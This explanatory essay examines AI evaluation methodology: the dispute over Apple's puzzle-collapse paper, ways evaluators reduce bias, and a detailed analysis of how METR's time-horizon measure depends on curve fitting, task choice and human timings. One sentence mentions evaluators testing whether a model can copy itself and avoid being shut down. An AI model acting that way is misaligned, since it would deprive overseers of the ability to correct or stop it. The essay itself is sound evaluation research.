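In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, reported that AI reasoning models suffer a "complete accuracy collapse" once puzzles become complex enough. The paper used four puzzles that could be made steadily harder. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks between pegs one at a time, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

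Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The Apple team had set such puzzles and scored every attempt as a failure. A short search program would have revealed the problem, but a collapse in performance would also have produced a score of zero on the largest puzzles.

Lawsen, who wrote the comment largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus, made the same kind of mistake. In an early draft, Lawsen argued that models failed at Tower of Hanoi because they ran out of room to write down the moves. The calculation assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, which they don't, and so put the limit at about seven disks, close to where models did fail. The corrected limit is 12 or 13 disks, well beyond that point. Lawsen also reported, based on a few trials, that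 models could write a program that solves 15 disks, but writing a well-known program is a different task from carrying out the moves.

In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They argued that their main finding still held because most models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, which has a 255-move solution, models typically made their first mistake around move 40.

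Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions. In the river-crossing puzzle, the model easily got 100 pairs across in a four-person boat but had trouble with five pairs in a three-person boat. In the Tower of Hanoi, it still had trouble at about eight disks, even when it had to give only a few moves at a time. Each side was therefore partly right about the models of that year, because the impossible puzzles had exaggerated the collapse but the model also had trouble with solvable ones.

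### What an evaluator can do about it

Before running a test, an evaluator can write down the expected result. This takes minutes, and the only drawback is that a wrong guess stays on the record. In the laboratory trial of AI help for novices, experts forecast the result beforehand, so readers could see that the actual result was surprisingly low. There is little direct evidence that writing down a guess makes anyone less biased, but it lets others check later whether surprising results got more scrutiny than expected ones.

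A stricter approach is to fix the items, weights and thresholds in advance. Zhu had predicted that adjusting for release date would cut the main factor's share of the common variation by at least 15 percentage points. The cut was 14.9 points. Counting each model once, instead of once per setting, would have given a cut of 24.1 points and met the prediction, but Zhu kept to the plan and reported the prediction as not met. The drawback is that a plan can include a poor choice or leave a choice unspecified. Zhu's plan didn't specify which statistical method to use for predicting scores, and the answer depended on the method.

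The evidence for advance plans comes mostly from other fields. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens reported in 2021 that 96 percent of ordinary psychology papers in their sample supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44 percent of papers that journals had accepted based on their plans, before results existed. The gap is very large, though some of it may arise because researchers choose this route for riskier ideas.

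An evaluator can also hold back some items, revise the test using only the rest, and then check whether the revised test behaves the same way on the held-back items. The automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index shows why this is needed, since it matched human scores on the agents used to adjust it but not on newer ones. Humanity's Last Exam keeps a private set of questions for a related purpose, to catch models that have learned the public ones. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K, and several families of models did clearly worse on them than on the originals, though the leading models' scores hardly dropped. But when questions are kept private, outsiders can't find the errors in them, as with CritPt.

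Auditing both passes and failures takes a lot of work. OpenAI's review of 138 tasks took at least 828 readings, and reviewing all 500 tasks would have taken 3,000. Auditing a random sample of the passes is a reasonable compromise. In the example with 100 questions, an evaluator could check all 30 failures and a random half of the 70 passes, then double the number of errors found among the passes. The corrected score would average 72, with a typical error of about two points.

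The auditors should not know which model gave an answer or whether it passed. One way to ensure this is to withhold the answers. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent read only the task definitions in 168 benchmarks, and it reported major faults in 25.7 percent of 34,285 tasks. Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9 percent, which suggests that faults lower scores more often than they raise them. The agent missed some faults in a separate check on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work. It found 14 of 21 faults that the benchmark's maintainers had decided to fix, even though it could also read records of models' attempts.

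Audits and repairs can introduce errors. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a scoring tool that could read only 44 percent of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) recounts an experiment in which language models rewrote faulty questions from TruthfulQA, and 56 to 68 percent of the rewritten questions had new flaws.

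An evaluator who revises a test should publish scores under both the old and new versions, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.1. METR has also had to correct its time-horizon estimates. Rerunning old models costs money, and some are no longer available, but having both scores lets readers distinguish a better model from a changed test. Ansari and colleagues published the number of questions before and after their audit. Without those counts, no one could see that Sol's gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from the questions they dropped. The score on the original questions with corrected answer keys would also help.

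The most demanding remedy is what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree settle on a test before anyone runs it. The two sides in the Apple dispute argued afterwards about which puzzles were solvable, how long an answer could be and whether a program counted as a solution. They could have settled all three beforehand. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, came close to this with a bet at the end of 2024. They agreed on ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027.

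Such agreements take time and need opponents who are willing to lose. They also don't reliably change minds. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people who were worried about AI and people who weren't to look together for questions whose answers would bring their views closer. After weeks of discussion, the two groups' estimates of the risk had barely moved. They did identify questions whose answers would shift their estimates somewhat, including whether evaluators such as METR find that a model can copy itself and avoid being shut down.

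## Every choice in one evaluation: METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Its chart of these "time horizons" is one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the *New York Times* has compared the chart to Moore's law, and it helped win support for slowing AI development. METR publishes its data and code, so outsiders can vary one choice at a time and see how much the result changes.

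### From passes and failures to hours

Thomas Kwa and other METR researchers introduced the time horizon in March 2025. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long humans take to complete the tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. The horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

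METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's passes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes people, h is the horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50 percent.

This is the item response formula again, with the logarithm of human time as the item's difficulty and the logarithm of h as the model's ability. Most users of that formula estimate difficulty from the test-takers' results. METR bases it on how long people take, so its scale has a unit that anyone can understand. This method assumes that whatever takes people longer is also harder for AI.

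In March 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and its published figures imply a slope of about 0.6. With these values, the formula gives the model a 75 percent chance of succeeding at a two-hour task and a 30 percent chance at a 48-hour one.

The 50 percent threshold is itself a choice. METR also reports an 80 percent horizon, which equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Opus 4.6 that is about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50 percent horizon from the same results. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa explained why there is no 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, and if even 2 percent of them were broken, every model's 99 percent horizon would come out as zero.

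A model with a two-hour horizon may succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than people.

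### Which tasks, and how much each counts

The suite behind most of the published figures, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in 79 families. Sixty-six of the tasks are very short, mostly under a minute. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of day-long machine learning research problems. Each task is self-contained, and a program scores it.

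Kwa wrote that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in a year or two. The choice of tasks therefore depends on a forecast of AI progress, and Kwa accepted that this could introduce selection bias. Like adversarial filtering, it probably makes models look weaker. Automated scoring tends to make them look stronger, because it favours work that models have practised, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

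Tasks in one family resemble each other, so METR gives each a weight of one over the square root of the family's size.

| Rule | Weight of each task in a family of 16 | Weight of the whole family |
|---|---|---|
| Plain counting | 1 | 16 |
| METR's rule | 1/4 | 4 |
| Equal families | 1/16 | 1 |

Under METR's rule, a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four tasks that each stand alone. This would be exactly right if results within the family had a correlation of 0.2, by the same formula that shows how little 20 runs of one chatbot add. For a family of four, the correlation would have to be a third. There is no obvious reason why results would be more correlated in small families than in large ones, so the square root is a compromise rather than a derived result. The choice makes little difference, since a METR research note of March 2026 by Alexander Barry found that dropping the weights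 changed horizons by less than 10 percent.

### Timing people

METR hires software engineers and specialists in machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and mostly attended leading universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people attempt each task. METR had no usable timings for 29 percent of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it relied on an expert's estimate for those.

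When several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa estimated that using ordinary averages would lengthen the task times by about 25 percent overall.

METR leaves failed attempts out of the timings, because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. This makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours, and two others give up after six. The recorded time is about two and a half hours, even though half of those who tried hadn't finished after six.

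The timings are also noisy. Barry estimated that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times came out too long by chance, so a model that solves them gets credit for more hours than it should.

### One model, several horizons

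In its March note, METR changed the choices one at a time. Opus 4.6's time horizon shifted most, because it was the strongest model and had the fewest tasks near its limit.

| Choice | Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| As published | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
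| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The noise adjustments are rough. Barry added extra noise to the task times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated the trend back to zero noise. He couldn't rule out a true reduction anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

Leaving out the suite's public tasks, 34 of the 228, cut Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40 percent. For most models the same step changed the result by 5 to 10 percent. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's drop came from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on three of these tasks where Opus 4.5 had succeeded half the time or less, and raised the success rate on a fourth from 25 to 86 percent. A handful of long tasks can shift a horizon by hours, which is a likelier explanation for the drop than memorised answers. A model that had seen the answers would be expected to make similar gains, but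 Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorised solutions. Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at Anthropic's own tests of speeding up code.

Barry considered the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. METR estimates this uncertainty by bootstrapping. It repeatedly redraws task families, tasks and attempts at random from those it has, and refits the curve each time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the resulting 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. All the figures in the table lie inside it. But redrawing from the same suite can't account for kinds of task that METR never wrote, so even this interval is too narrow for claims about software work in general.

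### How failures on easy tasks can lengthen a horizon

In the table's second row, counting every short task as a success lowers the 50 percent horizon by a quarter, even though it can only improve the model's record.

The shape of the logistic curve causes this. A steep curve gives a strong model an almost 100 percent chance of completing a one-minute task. Models sometimes fail such tasks, and the fitting method heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, so it flattens the whole curve to allow for these failures. A flatter curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length.

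Suppose a model's results pin the curve at 75 percent for two-hour tasks, and only the slope is in doubt.

| Slope β | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6 h | 1 h 30 min |
| 0.7 | 9 h 37 min | 1 h 20 min |
| 0.6 | 12 h 29 min | 1 h 14 min |

The 50 percent horizon doubles from the top row to the bottom row, even though the model performs equally well on two-hour tasks in both.

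This also explains an error that METR corrected on 3 March 2026. Its software had included a regularisation term, a penalty used to keep estimates from becoming extreme. The penalty grew with the square of the slope and made every curve slightly too flat. This made the best models' horizons too long, and the correction cut recent ones by up to 20 percent. For weak models, which fail most of the suite, the penalty had usually shortened the 50 percent horizon. The error therefore slightly exaggerated progress.

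Barry then tried eleven other ways of fitting the results, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent. A simple change, giving all models the same slope, produced the best predictions for families left out of the fit. METR's original curve made the newest models look more capable on long tasks and less reliable on short ones than most of the alternatives.

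### Whether a developer could game the chart

In late 2025, critics pointed out that the recent part of the chart depended on few tasks. The original suite had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, the range the best models were crossing that year. Short descriptions of them were public, and many of these tasks were cybersecurity contests or exercises in training machine learning models. A developer could buy or generate similar practice material and quickly raise its models' horizon. It could do this without considering METR at all, because cybersecurity and machine learning are commercially valuable.

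Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result shows how thin the evidence was. The model succeeded on about 60 percent of tasks between one and two hours long, but its horizon came out at just under an hour because it failed all six tasks that were two to four hours long.

METR staff conceded much of this. Kwa wrote that a suite of about 170 tasks had been large enough at first, but that its size was becoming a problem. A check using only the fully private tasks and the very short ones gave a doubling time of roughly eight months, close to the original seven, but with much wider error bars. Without the very short tasks, too little data remained for a fit, and in some resamples models appeared to do better on longer tasks.

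The critics also suspected that the logistic curve alone produced the steady exponential trend. The staff had the stronger argument on this point, because many different curves give the same trend. Each in effect finds the task length at which a model goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing. But this reply doesn't address the concern about gaming, since a developer that trained on similar tasks would still raise its models' horizon under any of those curves.

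### Slow contractors and tidy tasks

In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticized how METR measured the time humans take on its tasks. METR recruited many of its testers through its staff's professional contacts instead of sampling the profession, and it paid them by the hour, which gives people little reason to hurry. In METR's own comparison, the maintainers of its software, who knew the code, fixed the same problems 5 to 18 times faster than contractors did. Witkin also objected that the tasks are far tidier than real work and that AI did worse on the messier ones.

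If the maintainers' speed were the standard for every task, Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon would shrink to between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes. METR itself says that its task times probably overstate how long an expert needs, because its testers lack the background that people have in their own jobs. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

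Both standards are legitimate for different questions. A company choosing between a contractor and an AI for a one-off job should compare the AI with the contractor, while one wondering whether AI can replace an engineer who has run a system for five years should compare it with that engineer. It is a mistake to read "12 hours" on the chart as a day and a half of that engineer's work.

The point about pay is weaker because nobody has measured how much it slowed people down. Leaving out failed attempts biases the times downward, so the human baseline is biased in both directions.

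The objection that the tasks are too tidy is harder to answer. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and require no contact with colleagues. Using faster testers would rescale the horizon, but the tasks still wouldn't resemble a job in which someone first has to find out what the client wants. METR also found in later work that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole product instead of relying on automated scoring.

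### Other kinds of work

METR has applied the same method outside software. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of the models' poor vision, so a two-hour software horizon would correspond to one to three minutes. Kwa added that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

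In some domains, the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed at it. The length of video-understanding tasks had little to do with model success. OpenAI found that the price of freelance programming jobs, which should reflect the hours involved, didn't predict success either, and Kwa wrote that he still didn't know why. Human time was also a poor guide to AI success in the large study of workers' tasks by Mertens and colleagues, which Nguyen and Fithian cite. One can still compute a 50 percent horizon from such results, but it wouldn't separate the tasks a model can do from the ones it can't.

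### When ten times longer isn't ten times harder

Even within METR's software tasks, human time is a better measure of difficulty in some ranges than in others. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the models' results, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time.

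The curve rose almost in a straight line, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Half-hour tasks were only slightly harder for AI than two-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

The change most affected estimates for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. Some of these models' new estimates fell outside METR's 95 percent intervals. Estimates for the strongest models barely changed. Nguyen and Fithian's versions predicted held-out results better than METR's method on all 12 of their measures, which included three ways of weighting the families. For most individual models, however, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

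Nguyen and Fithian also took each model's general ability from their analysis, ignoring human time, and rescaled it. The results matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own improved horizons did. The chart may therefore be tracking a general score on METR's suite, labeled in minutes and hours. It would still show which models are better just as well, but "twice the horizon" would not have a fixed meaning.

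Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, goes further, arguing that benchmark results may support only an ordering of models, not how much better one is than another. If so, benchmarks couldn't show whether AI progress is speeding up. This seems too strong for METR's tasks, because human completion time predicted difficulty well over most of the range, but the argument does fit tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

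### Why the growth rate is steadier than the horizons

In November 2026, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* factored in the uncertainty in the human timings, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14 percent. Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

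The reason is simple. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, and the ratio between two models stays the same. Such an error only changes the date at which the trend reaches a given level:

delay = doubling time × log₂(factor)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error in the time horizon shifts the date AI reaches a given horizon by about four months. Even if Witkin's maintainers were the right standard and were 5 to 18 times faster on every task, AI would reach any given horizon about 8 to 15 months later than the chart suggests.

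An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, but Kwa argued that the change would be small because the tasks cover a roughly 10,000-fold range of lengths. If the times were accurate for the shortest tasks and double the true values for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between, the true doubling time would be only about 8 percent longer than the measured one.

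That defence works better for the long-run trend than for the recent one. If horizons appear to rise from one hour to eight in a year, they appear to double every four months. But if the eight-hour tasks really take four hours, the true rise is fourfold and the doubling time is six months. Kwa credited a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raised a similar concern, that METR's stronger testers may have attempted the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data to check.

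The method also gave a similar trend on a separate benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, where *WeirdML time horizons* found a doubling time of about five months. The human completion times were estimates from language models, and the few available comparisons suggested that these were much too high. The result therefore supports the trend far more than it supports any single horizon.

### The November 2026 update

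By May 2026 the suite could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, according to a notice METR included when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart.

METR responded with a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If the original seven-month doubling had continued from 50 minutes in March 2025, the horizon would have been about six hours. The reported figure is more than four times that, a larger difference than any one of the modelling choices above would produce, so progress on such tasks very probably did speed up. The exact rate is less certain because the 50-minute and 27-hour figures come from different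 tasks.

In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60 percent chance of it falling between 15 and 40. By March, after Opus 4.6's result, she thought that was much too low. With a horizon of 27 hours in November, her January forecast looks fairly good, as far as results from different task suites can be compared.

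METR also added work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expected trends on such work to remain hard to establish. The measurements depend on ratings by METR's own staff, which have no unit like the hour.

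Records of real use posed a sharper challenge. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google reported about tasks inside their own companies. For matched models at 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied.

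The size of that gap is uncertain because Naam's comparison figures are converted from Epoch AI's capability scores rather than measured by METR, and because some of the tasks that employees gave the models may have been impossible. The slower growth matters more than the gap, since a constant difference between tidy and messy work would not change the doubling time. If models improve at real work at a different rate, METR's doubling time of 3.6 months doesn't apply to that work.

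### Which claims survive the choices

The best supported claim is that AI models have improved enormously, and roughly exponentially, at self-contained software tasks that can be scored automatically. This holds if you change the weights, the curve, the human timings or the way of averaging those timings. The doubling time also remains a matter of months, but whether the recent figure is closer to three and a half months or five depends on long tasks whose human times are poorly known.

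The estimate for any single model is much less certain. The published horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but Kwa wrote in January that he had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, since an unlucky choice of tasks affects both models, but he saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10 or 20 percent ahead of the last.

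Long forecasts depend heavily on choices that the data can't settle. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models of progress to METR's results. The models fit past results equally well but gave very different forecasts. In January, Kwa still used the long-run trend to forecast a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, in 2030. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it would reach that length in under ten months. Kwa also noted that in one well-known forecast of when AI will automate programming, a single assumption about how quickly future doublings speed up could move the date from 2028 to 2050.

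METR's time horizon doesn't support claims about jobs in general, because neither the tasks nor the human testers are representative of those jobs. So a 27-hour horizon is not evidence that an AI can do three days of an experienced employee's work.

A time horizon is also too imprecise for a rule with a fixed cut-off. If a safety policy had required extra precautions for models with horizons of ten hours or more, Opus 4.6 would have needed them under the published estimate of 11 hours 59 minutes, but not under the estimate of 7 hours 11 minutes based on private tasks alone.
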